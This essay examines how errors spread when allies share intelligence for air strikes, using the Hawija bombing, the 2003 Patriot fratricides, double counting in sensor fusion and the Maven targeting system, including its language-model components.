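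The missing figure for the weight of explosives mattered a great deal, because the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of that weight. If planners assume one tonne and the sheds hold eight, the damage reaches twice as far and covers four times the area. With 27 tonnes, it reaches three times as far and covers nine times the area. These weights are only illustrative, and buildings and terrain change the result. But planners who know that a site holds explosives and don't know how much can't properly estimate the harm. According to the Dutch cabinet, the coalition's commander relied partly on his own experience to judge how large the explosion would be. The commission found that he knowingly took a risk because he gave great weight to stopping the car bombs, which often killed many civilians in Iraq.

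The Dutch detachment relied entirely on American intelligence. Its team at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar lacked the right mix of people to assess that intelligence independently. The cabinet admits that the Netherlands could judge only in the last phases of the process whether others had followed the right procedures. Checking procedures is a much weaker safeguard than checking whether the intelligence was correct.

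The Dutch red card holders took one extra precaution by asking the Americans to move the attack from 9 p.m. to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. The commission considered this careful, and it was, given the facts the red card holders had. But a late strike does little to protect people asleep at home if the blast reaches their houses, and the red card holders had no independent way of knowing that it would.

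A better Dutch team might not have prevented the deaths. The commission thought the right staff could have assessed the intelligence and the choice of weapon more carefully, but it did not conclude that the outcome would have been different. The Americans had worked on the target for months and still missed the explosives. The building was a bomb factory, so a Dutch analyst who checked only what it was used for would have agreed with them.

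A second Dutch strike is a clearer example of a false claim passing between allies. On 22 March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed homes at a university complex in Mosul and killed seven civilians. The pilots had received incorrect American intelligence that the site belonged to Islamic State, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*. The firm represents the families, but it also reports that the Dutch defence ministry apologised for the mistake in March 2026 and offered compensation. A new check on who lived there might have prevented that strike, whereas in Hawija someone would have had to find out what was inside the sheds.

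The death toll in Hawija remains uncertain. Soon after the strike, US Central Command cited public sources that put it at about 70, probably a mixture of fighters and civilians. No coalition ground troops were near enough to count the dead. The commission's figure of at least 70 covers only civilians. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counts at least 85 civilian deaths. It interviewed 119 affected civilians in 2021 and 2022 and has returned to the town since.

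### What the Dutch government changed

The commission criticised the government's dependence on American intelligence and its conduct before and after the strike. Ministers had avoided telling parliament that they were joining a war, and they repeatedly gave it incomplete and incorrect information about Hawija. The commission made eight recommendations, including posting properly prepared experts where targeting decisions are made, strengthening the Dutch intelligence position and agreeing a clear compensation scheme for every mission. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* notes that the minister accepted all of them.

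The most relevant change to targeting began in July 2015, a month after the strike, when the Netherlands strengthened its team in Qatar, at first with a legal adviser and later with intelligence officers. When Dutch F-16s returned to the campaign in 2018, a national approval authority with a team of experts replaced the lone red card holder. The authority must approve every Dutch strike. The cabinet has promised to include such a team in relevant future missions, with at least legal and intelligence expertise. It also plans for targeting specialists in the Netherlands to help personnel in the field assess a partner's intelligence.

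The commission reopened its inquiry in 2025 because the ministry had found footage that it had told the commission no longer existed. A Dutch F-16 had filmed the site on the morning after the attack, and the recording had been in two military archives the whole time. A separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had hidden it deliberately, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). In an addendum of January 2026, the Sorgdrager commission confirmed that the Dutch intelligence position in Iraq had been structurally inadequate, and asked for an assessment of whether the military intelligence service now meets a higher standard.

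Other investigators cleared the detachment's commander of improperly filling in his report on the strike. He had telephoned the ministry within hours to warn of possible civilian casualties, but did not include this suspicion in the report. Dutch detachments recorded only what they or a coalition partner had established as fact. Of more than 500 such reports from 2014 to 2016, only one mentioned suspected civilian casualties. Because no troops were on the ground to establish the facts, this practice was bound to leave most suspicions out of the records, and later planners could learn little from those records.

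### Compensation and the court case

The Netherlands has spent €4,424,855 on two projects in Hawija that repaired farming and industrial infrastructure and helped clear rubble. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* reported that the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Hawija on 15 January 2026 for what he called an error based on inaccurate intelligence. More community projects are planned, but the Dutch government still refuses to pay individual victims.

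The Dutch government's reasons for opposing individual compensation over Hawija have shifted. In March 2025 the cabinet said that, ten years on, it was almost impossible to establish who had suffered what damage, and very complicated to exclude former Islamic State sympathisers. In April 2026 the Dutch programme BOOS and the investigative platform Investico argued that there was enough information to identify individual victims. By June a new minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, was telling parliament that practical difficulty had never been the only or the main argument. She also feared setting a precedent and paying some people arbitrarily, according to ANP's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). Two of the governing parties were open to individual payments.

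The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, then asked the government to examine limited payments in well-documented cases. The minister declined on 13 July. In a note of the same date, the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2026) objected that this would create an inequality the cabinet could not explain. The objection has some force, since a family might miss out only because its papers burned. But paying nobody is a harsh way to treat everyone equally, and the offer to the Mosul families shows that individual payments are possible, at least in a smaller case.

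Victims and relatives are also suing the Dutch state in The Hague. The state maintains that the attack was lawful. It also argues that its forces could not have known the bombing would hit civilians, and in January 2024 the court ordered it to explain this claim and supply documents, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. The case was still pending in July 2026. A ruling against the state could lead to individual damages. Originator control may matter here, because much of the intelligence behind the strike was American and the Netherlands cannot release it freely.

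### When the provider has doubts

A country that supplies intelligence, by contrast, knows where the information came from but may not know what an ally will do with it. In November 2025, CNN's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Britain reportedly believed that the American strikes on such boats were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them.

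CNN relied on unnamed sources for its report that the UK had stopped sharing some intelligence with the US. Downing Street did not deny the report, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*, and a Pentagon official told The Daily Beast that the department doesn't discuss intelligence matters. Neither response confirms the report. The reported restriction covered only intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, not intelligence sharing in general.

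Using a partner's intelligence for a new purpose can also remove a check on it. A coastguard crew that stops a boat on a British tip searches it for drugs. If the tip is wrong, the crew loses some time and some innocent people are frightened. If an aircraft destroys the boat instead, nobody searches it first, so the tip has to be right. Britain could therefore have had good reason to withhold intelligence it once shared freely, even if that intelligence was no less accurate than before.

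Other governments took similar steps, some of them publicly. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025), citing CNN's sources, reported that Canada wanted to keep working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his security forces to suspend intelligence sharing while the attacks continued. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats in the US House of Representatives, raised these reports with the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. They also cited the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, who had said in October that they were sharing less with the United States. The Dutch officials mentioned politicisation and human rights, and their restrictions also affected intelligence on Russia, so they were not responding only to the boat strikes.

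In *Other Countries Should Push Back on Lawless Executions at Sea* (December 2025), Human Rights Watch urged governments that work with the United States against drug smuggling to make sure they were not complicit, including through the intelligence they share. These accounts all date from late 2025, and governments may have changed their practice since.

Canada's condition is narrower than Colombia's suspension but probably harder to enforce. An American analyst may combine a Canadian report with several others, and Canada may never learn whether its report contributed to a strike. Withholding the report prevents this more reliably, but it also deprives the coastguard of information that could have led to an arrest.

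### The United States and Israel in 2026

The United States and Israel both have large intelligence services, so in the campaign against Iran neither depended on its partner as much as the Netherlands did in Iraq. RUSI describes a joint offensive that began on 28 February 2026, with nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours by some accounts and hundreds a day for five weeks. It also describes each country's targeting system. Israel stores targets before a war in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them. The United States manages its targets in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and NATO also uses.

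RUSI does not describe a common target list, a division of targets between the two countries or any rules for exchanging intelligence. Some coordination is a safe inference, because aircraft and missiles from two countries can't attack the same territory within hours of each other unless the countries agree on times and areas. They probably also exchanged intelligence about targets. The decades of data behind the strikes could include allied intelligence, but RUSI does not identify the sources.

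It would be a much stronger claim that an Israeli record put a particular building on an American target list, or the reverse, and that nobody rechecked it. That claim needs evidence about that building, such as where the nomination came from and when the last picture was taken.

### What partners could change

The simplest improvement is to attach a short description of the source to the summary and keep it there. For the warehouse, it could read, "One satellite picture from 2019, contents not seen, no later reporting." The small ally would then know exactly what to doubt, and the description would reveal very little, since everyone knows that large countries have satellites. But if the source were an informant inside a bomb factory, even a date and the words "one person" could help the enemy find the informant, so the description would sometimes have to be vague where it matters most. The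 recipient also has to trust that the description is honest.

When the large ally can't describe its source, the small ally can still ask what assumptions the claim depends on. In Hawija, a reviewer could have asked how much explosive the estimate allowed for, and how many houses would be in danger if the true amount were eight times as large. Answering these questions would not have exposed the source. If nobody knew the amount, that would have been a reason to ask for more surveillance or to delay the strike.

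A national veto works better if the people who hold it have access to the evidence. The Dutch approval team is an improvement because it includes an intelligence officer and must actively consent. But the cabinet admits that the team's position in a coalition will depend on what partners allow. It has also rejected making access to partners' classified information a condition of joining a coalition, since that would rule out almost all of them. The team could therefore have the authority to refuse a target but see only a summary of the evidence.

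A fast pace of strikes also limits the veto. The Netherlands used weapons a little over 2,100 times during two periods over Iraq and Syria totalling about 33 months, or about twice a day. A small team can question two strikes a day, but at the pace of the war against Iran, even a small ally's share could easily be too many for such a team. RUSI expects commanders to delegate most such decisions in a large war. Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web, which is to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, would use allied as well as British data to find and strike targets quickly. One of its principles is that legal and security checks must speed up targeting. RUSI's researchers object that checks inherently take time, which surely applies to a national review of an ally's evidence.

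RUSI recommends that allies align their targeting policies, procedures and systems before a war. If their systems are not connected, one force may flag a site because of the danger to civilians while an ally's system wrongly marks it as a legitimate target. A shared record of such warnings would help. Several technology and defence companies, including Thales and Leonardo, funded the study, which is a reason for some caution about its interest in connected systems, although RUSI says it kept its independence. Connected systems would also spread a wrong record faster. If every ally read the 2019 entry on the warehouse, they would all agree that it held ammunition, and because they agreed, they might see no need for a new picture.

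The Dutch are also seeking a letter of intent with countries they often fight alongside. It would list what partners should settle before a mission, such as how they will share intelligence and information about civilians in the area. Other governments have to agree to the letter, and it would not guarantee access to any particular report because it only lists topics. The cabinet has separately made a promise that doesn't require their consent. If Dutch forces can't get suitable posts in the targeting process, use their own intelligence or see enough of a partner's, the government will weigh the risk and tell parliament if it decides to accept it.

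## How sensor fusion can count one report as several

A shared record can mislead allies even more when it reaches them by several routes. Suppose the small ally's headquarters receives three reports that the warehouse in the port town holds ammunition: one from the large ally, one from a neighbouring country's staff and one from a shared digital map. All three are based on the same satellite picture from 2019. This is circular reporting, in which people mistake one report that arrives by several routes for several separate reports. A careful analyst might notice the matching wording, but software that combines reports automatically will count three unless its designers have made it check for copies.

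### From a radar echo to a labelled target

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. Air defence units and platforms such as the Maven Smart System depend on it. If an ally's radar and a drone's camera both pick up an army truck near the warehouse, the software performs four tasks, though designers divide and order them differently.

The software has to detect the truck by separating its signal from the background. If the detection threshold is too low, the software mistakes a metal roof for a vehicle, and if it is too high, the software misses the truck.

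The software then has to match the radar echo to the object in the drone's picture and start a track, a running record of one object's position and movement. It may merge the army truck with a bread van 50 metres behind it, giving the van the army label. Or it may fail to recognise that the echo and the picture show the same truck and display two trucks, which a staff officer could read as the start of a convoy.

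To estimate the truck's position, the software gives more weight to the more precise sensor. The estimate will be off if somebody has overstated a sensor's precision, or if one clock runs late, since a truck at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second.

The last step is to classify the object from its shape, speed or radio replies. The rules can be too broad or lack a category for the actual object, so the system can label a flour truck as the military type it most resembles.

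A mistake at any step carries over to the next, and the commander may see only a symbol on a map. Double counting is harder to spot than the other errors because every input can be genuine.

### What three copies do to a probability

Bayes' rule is the correct way to update a belief when a report arrives. In its simplest form, the new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how often such a report appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false.

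The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before any report, the warehouse is equally likely to be military or civilian, so the odds that it is military are 1 to 1. A source reports "military" for 90% of military sites and, by mistake, for 20% of civilian ones. One such report multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which makes them 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%.

If three sources each examine the building for themselves and all report "military", the odds become 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91 to 1, which is a probability of 98.9%. Multiplying is valid only if the sources make their mistakes independently, so that one source's error on a civilian building makes the others no more likely to err. If the other two merely repeat the first, they will report "military" whenever it does, even when it is wrong. Their reports then multiply the odds by 1, so the probability stays at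 82%, but a system that assumes independence will still show 98.9%.

| Reports received | Probability of "military" that the evidence supports | Probability the system shows if it assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| One "military" | 82% | 82% |
| Three independent "military" | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Three copies of one "military" | 82% | 98.9% |
| Three copies, then a fresh "civilian" | 36% | 92% |

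Among 100 sites like this one, about 18 would be civilian, while a commander who trusted the screen would expect one.

The last row of the table is probably the most worrying. Suppose a drone operator with the same error rates looks at the building today and reports "civilian". The operator would report this for 10% of military sites and 80% of civilian ones, so the report divides the odds of "military" by eight. If the system has counted the earlier report, based on a 2019 photograph, only once, the odds fall to about 0.56 to 1, and the building is more likely civilian than not. If it has counted that report three times, the odds are still 11 to 1 in favour of "military".

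Reports are often only partly independent. If a second analyst copies the first analyst half the time and checks independently the other half, two reports of "military" imply an 88% probability that the target is military, compared with 95% for two independent checks. This calculation requires knowing how often the second analyst copies, which usually nobody has measured.

### What copies do to a position

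Double counting also distorts position estimates. Engineers describe the uncertainty of an estimate by its variance, the average squared error. A variance of 100 m² means a typical error of about 10 metres. To fuse two independent estimates, the software adds the inverses of their variances: 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50. The fused estimate has a variance of 50 m² and a typical error of about 7 metres. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the variance should stay at 100 m². Software that counts ten copies as independent will calculate a variance of 10 m², a typical error of about 3 metres, when the typical error is still about 10 metres.

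False precision can then stop the software from matching a new reading to the right object. Suppose a new radar reading, also with a variance of 100 m², puts the truck 40 metres from the old estimate, and the software treats a reading as a different object if the gap is more than three times its typical size. If the old estimate's variance is correctly recorded as 100 m², the gap has a variance of 200 m² and a typical size of 14 metres. A gap of 40 metres is just within the limit, so the software combines the two and moves the truck halfway. If the software has counted ten copies of the old report as independent, it calculates a typical gap of only 10.5 metres. It then rejects the match and starts a second track, so the screen shows two trucks when there is only one.

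Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a cautious alternative in 1997, called covariance intersection:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹, with ω between 0 and 1

P₁ and P₂ are the uncertainties of the two estimates, and P is the uncertainty of the result. In one dimension they are variances. For a position on a map they are covariance matrices, which also describe how errors in different directions are correlated. Ordinary fusion gives each estimate a weight of 1, while covariance intersection splits a total weight of 1 between them, so two copies can never count for more than one report. If both estimates have a variance of 100 m², the result is 100 m² for every ω. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to be consistent for any ω in this range, which means the result is not presented as more precise than the evidence supports.

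This caution makes the result less precise than it could be whenever the estimates really are independent. The variance stays at 100 m² when it could have been 50 m², so the typical error is about 40% larger than necessary. *State Estimation* calls such results pessimistic because the method treats all the data as fully correlated. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through a similar example and attributes the difference to not knowing the correlation.

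The method is still better than ignoring one of the sensors. Suppose one radar has a variance of 100 m² from north to south and 400 m² from east to west, and another has the reverse. With ω at one half, the fused variance is 160 m² in both directions. It would be 80 m² if the radars were treated as independent, but 160 m² is still more balanced than the result from either radar alone.

### Why allied networks send reports in circles

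A single headquarters that receives every raw measurement can count each one once. Allies have reasons to exchange finished tracks instead, since a track uses less bandwidth and reveals less about the sensor. Combining such estimates is called track-to-track fusion, and *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) recommends a different method depending on whether the correlation between the estimates is known, unknown or absent. A headquarters that receives a foreign track often can't tell which case applies.

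Suppose country A's radar identifies a truck as military, and A sends its track to B. B's drone operator independently agrees. B combines the two reports under a new track number and sends the result to C. C also receives A's track directly, so it counts A's radar twice. If C then sends its combined track back to A, A may mistake its own radar reading for an ally's confirmation. This can repeat with every update, increasing the apparent certainty each time.

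*Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (2017) calls this double counting of common information "data incest", and *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) calls it "rumor propagation".

C can correct for the double counting exactly by multiplying the two estimates and dividing by whatever they share. In the warehouse example, A's track has odds of 4.5 to 1, and B's has 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 91 to 1, and dividing by the shared 4.5 brings that back to about 20 to 1, which is right for two real observations. But C must know exactly what A and B have in common, and according to *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning*, keeping track of common information usually takes heavy computation. Secrecy between allies is another obstacle, because the details that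 a country removes from a summary to protect its source are often the ones that would show that a report is a copy.

Countries can share an error without relaying reports to each other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that measurements also become correlated when they depend on the same map or prior assumption. If A and B both load the 2019 database entry, each may use it to classify any truck near the warehouse as an ammunition truck, so their labels would have the same source even though their drones are separate.

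### The Patriot attacks of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects, tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire missiles at them. The inquiries into the shootdowns found serious faults in matching and classification, but did not describe relayed copies of reports.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the classification rules covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that the jet fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the rules should have been limited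 to the known threat from Iraq.

The battery also tried identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft and waits for a reply, but it received none. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented that reply too. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

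US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in what it called perceived self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The second case is closer to circular reporting. On 2 April a battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence headquarters, which labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident". The headquarters ordered two missiles fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

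Both radars had detected something, so the second detection was good evidence that an object was there, but it was much weaker evidence that the object was a missile. Although Central Command did not explain the misidentification in its summary, both batteries used the same kind of system, so whatever caused one to misidentify the jet as a missile could easily have caused the other to do the same.

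How much the second report added depended on whether its errors were independent of the first's. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The odds that an object is a missile therefore start at 1 to 4,000. If, for illustration, the software flags 99% of missiles and one aircraft in 1,000, an alarm multiplies those odds by 990, which makes the object about 20% likely to be a missile. A second alarm with independent errors would raise that to 99.6%, but one caused by the same fault would leave it at 20%.

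Patriot did better than these invented rates. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US batteries, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. That ratio of 4.5 to 1 happens to match the odds from one report on the warehouse. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it, so operators had little reason to suspect that two batteries could be wrong in the same way.

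Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, described another possible mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. He suggested that two similar radars tracking one object in the same mode could create a false missile on the screen. Postol calls this a guess, and the public summary of the Defense Science Board's report does not mention it.

The Defense Science Board was more concerned about too little fusion than about duplicate reports. It found that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", though people tended to assume air defence systems matched and shared their tracks. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board wanted a better shared air picture and more control for operators. Better links would probably have helped the isolated battery that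 shot down the Tornado.

Matching remains a problem with newer equipment. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that both jets carried the label "unknown". People on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16, the data network linking ships and jets, were working properly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's IFF data was sometimes stale or did not match the tracks on another network.

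If IFF and Link 16 are both faulty, their failure to mark an aircraft as friendly should hardly change the odds that it is hostile, even though the operator seems to have two reasons for suspicion. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other warships, so a second ship could have agreed with the Gettysburg and been wrong for the same reason.

### Tags and cautious mathematics

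The most direct remedy for copied reports is a provenance tag, which briefly describes the source and includes a number identifying the original observation. If all three reports on the warehouse carry the same number, the software counts them as one. The number can be random, so the small ally would learn that the reports share an origin without learning what it is. This would partly answer the secrecy objection, though a recipient might still infer something from how many reports depend on one source.

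Tags are easy to lose. An officer who retypes a summary may leave the tag out, and an ally's system may have no field for it. Tags also become unwieldy when a track rests on thousands of measurements. Different tags don't prove that the errors are independent. For example, the two batteries near Karbala would have had different tags because each made its own observation.

Where the origins are unclear, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends exchanging the difference between each new measurement and the system's prediction, since these differences are closer to independent than finished estimates. When that is not enough, it recommends covariance intersection. It also advises comparing a system's estimated error with its actual error. If a truck's track is listed as accurate to 3 metres but good new measurements are repeatedly 15 metres away, something is probably wrong, perhaps because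 the system has counted a measurement twice. This check requires new measurements, so it can't be used for a warehouse that nobody has looked at since 2019.

Recent research tries to recover some of the lost precision. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) argues that covariance intersection is the optimal method for cautiously fusing estimates whose correlation is unknown, so any large gain will probably have to come from knowing more about the correlation. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) studies a related method that gives tighter results by assuming that two estimates share some information but are otherwise independent. *DIFNet* (2025) uses a neural network to fuse sensors whose measurement errors have an unknown correlation, but a network trained on one group of sensors may not suit a coalition that a new partner has just joined.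 The dispute over the warehouse is about what the building is, whereas much of this work concerns robots and sensor networks that need to locate things.

*Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* mentions a generalisation of covariance intersection to any kind of probability. For a choice between military and civilian, it averages the odds (using a geometric mean) instead of multiplying them. Three copies of a report then correctly stay at 82%, but three independent reports also stay at 82%, so sending more people to look could never make a commander more certain. A sensible system would need tags to identify the reports whose odds it can safely multiply, and would average the rest.

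### When the original is wrong

Tags and cautious fusion can stop confidence from rising without reason, but they can't correct a false report. With perfect tags, the small ally would know that its three reports came from one satellite picture, and its system would show 82% confidence, but the report would still be wrong because the building holds flour.

Even 82% is too high if the record is old. Suppose a third of the army's stores have moved out since 2019 and no civilian buildings have become military. The same report then supports only about 55%. Somebody has to adjust for the record's age separately, because counting the reports correctly doesn't show how quickly they go out of date.

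Covariance intersection has a similar limit, because its guarantee holds only if the uncertainty given for each estimate is not too small. In 1999 the CIA placed the directorate in Belgrade about 300 metres from its true location. If an analyst had entered that position with a typical error of 10 metres, the method would have kept the 10-metre figure and left the aim point on the embassy.

Only a new look at the building would reveal the flour. Whoever studies the new video should preferably not see the old label first, because their report may then partly repeat it.

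## What targeting recommendation systems do and do not verify

Software could arrange that new look at the warehouse. The Maven Smart System, the platform Palantir built for the US military, receives fresh satellite pictures and drone video of many places on its map, along with stored records such as the 2019 entry. It can recommend a target based on either. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

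### From data feed to strike order

Maven first collects data from feeds that include satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Bloomberg reported more than 150 feeds, and CSIS gives 179 for the version that CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, was using in 2024. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) adds that Maven cross-references military databases such as those of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The number of feeds does not show how much data Maven has on any one building. Perhaps three of the 179 hold anything about the warehouse, and one of those may be the old record.

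Collecting data doesn't verify that a warehouse is military, but it can make checking easier. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If the warehouse's old record and a new picture appear on the same screen, an analyst can compare them quickly.

Computer-vision models then search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything they recognise. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has run this part of the project, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the task as telling an object from a non-object, which is a test of appearance. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, says Maven can automatically identify enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. A vehicle has a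 recognisable shape, but the software has to infer a stockpile under a roof from other evidence, such as trucks outside or an entry in a database.

Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful strike. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and the survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost his right arm. He said the men were friends driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people in it were civilians.

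An operator next turns the detection into a target entry. theiceman's *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated this on stage in March 2026 with the words "Left click, right click, left click". This is the first point at which a person may check the software's label. CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for reviewing these labels and that Maven makes the review quick. Confirming that a yellow box contains a truck should be quick, but finding out whose truck it is and why it is parked there takes longer. The public demonstrations move straight from the detection to the available weapons, though a command may require more of its operators than a demonstration at a sales conference shows.

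Maven can also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance at a commander's request, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The ranking relies on each target's label without verifying it. This can make a false label more dangerous, because a flour store near a port that is mislabeled as an ammunition store will rank high on a list where it should not appear.

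For each target, an algorithm then proposes aircraft or other weapons and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. These calculations test whether a strike is possible, but not whether the target contains ammunition or flour.

Finally, the request goes up the chain of command for approval inside the same software, according to a Georgetown University report quoted by The Stack. The approver can reject the target or ask for a new picture. But they mostly see what the earlier steps produced, so unless somebody has ordered vetting, they may be the first person to ask what the building is for. After the strike, Maven can store the damage assessment and, according to Klare, use it to produce a new target list within minutes. If the assessment records "ammunition store destroyed" when the building was something else, that false record helps shape the next list.

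A different kind of software, change detection, could catch the error by comparing new images with a known baseline and flagging differences. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from an American group that advocates faster adoption of AI, calls the technology mature but says that US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to examine imagery. If the software had run continuously since 2019, it would probably have flagged the day the army trucks stopped coming. But if somebody had set the baseline after the merchant moved in, it would have found nothing unusual, because the baseline would already have included flour deliveries.

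### Why a confidence score is not a verification

A detection model usually attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each label. It has learned from hand-labelled images, and the score rises as a new image looks more like the training images with that label. If the model is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.95 have the right label, but only for images like those used to test the model. The Modern War Institute at West Point (2026) warns that machine-learning algorithms are reliable only in conditions that match their training.

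Suppose the camera feed over the port town labels an object outside the warehouse "truck, 0.95". To conclude that the warehouse is an ammunition store, an analyst must also believe that the truck belongs to the army, that the army is using the building rather than just parking beside it, and that it stores ammunition there rather than other supplies. If these have hypothetical probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, each given the claims before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.48, but the screen shows only the 0.95 for the truck.

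The share of a model's identifications that are correct also depends on where it is used. A model might recognise 90% of army trucks and mistake 2% of civilian lorries for them. At an army depot with 500 army trucks and 50 civilian lorries, it would identify about 450 army trucks correctly and mistake one lorry for an army truck, so nearly all its identifications would be correct. In a port town with 50 army trucks and 5,000 civilian lorries, it would identify 45 army trucks correctly and mistake 100 lorries for army trucks. Only 31% of its identifications would then be correct, even though the same model might give an individual lorry the same score in both places.

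Legal status is even further from what the model measures. Whether a building is a lawful target depends on its use and on what its destruction would achieve, neither of which is visible in an image of its roof. A model trained on pictures labelled "lawful target" would learn to predict which buildings the labellers believed were lawful targets.

The score also does not fall as an image ages. A 2019 image that scored 0.95 that year will score 0.95 today, because its pixels have not changed. The screen therefore has to show the age of a record separately. The date alone would help, and a rule that blocks approval when the latest observation is more than, say, 30 days old would help more.

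### What the language models add

Maven's vision models process images. Since late 2024 the platform has also used large language models, which work mainly with text and answer questions in ordinary English. The first was Anthropic's Claude, supplied through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes tools that search users' uploaded documents, build assistants for particular tasks and help decide which intelligence may be shared with allies. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and suggest courses of action.

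Reports differ on what targeting recommendation systems did in Iran. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints a Washington Post story in which three people familiar with Maven said it provided targeting and priorities in real time, with Claude embedded in it. The Decoder summarises the Post as saying the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon was reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, says Claude does not directly recommend targets and mostly coordinates Maven's other parts.

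These accounts may be compatible, since the Post's sources described the combined system. A language model can also influence a choice without recommending anything. If a planner asks for a summary of 50 target folders, the model selects which details to keep, and it can omit a caveat as easily as a human analyst summarising a report for an ally. A legal evaluation by a language model would have the same weakness as the validation board, because it would rely on the folder's description of the building without verifying it.

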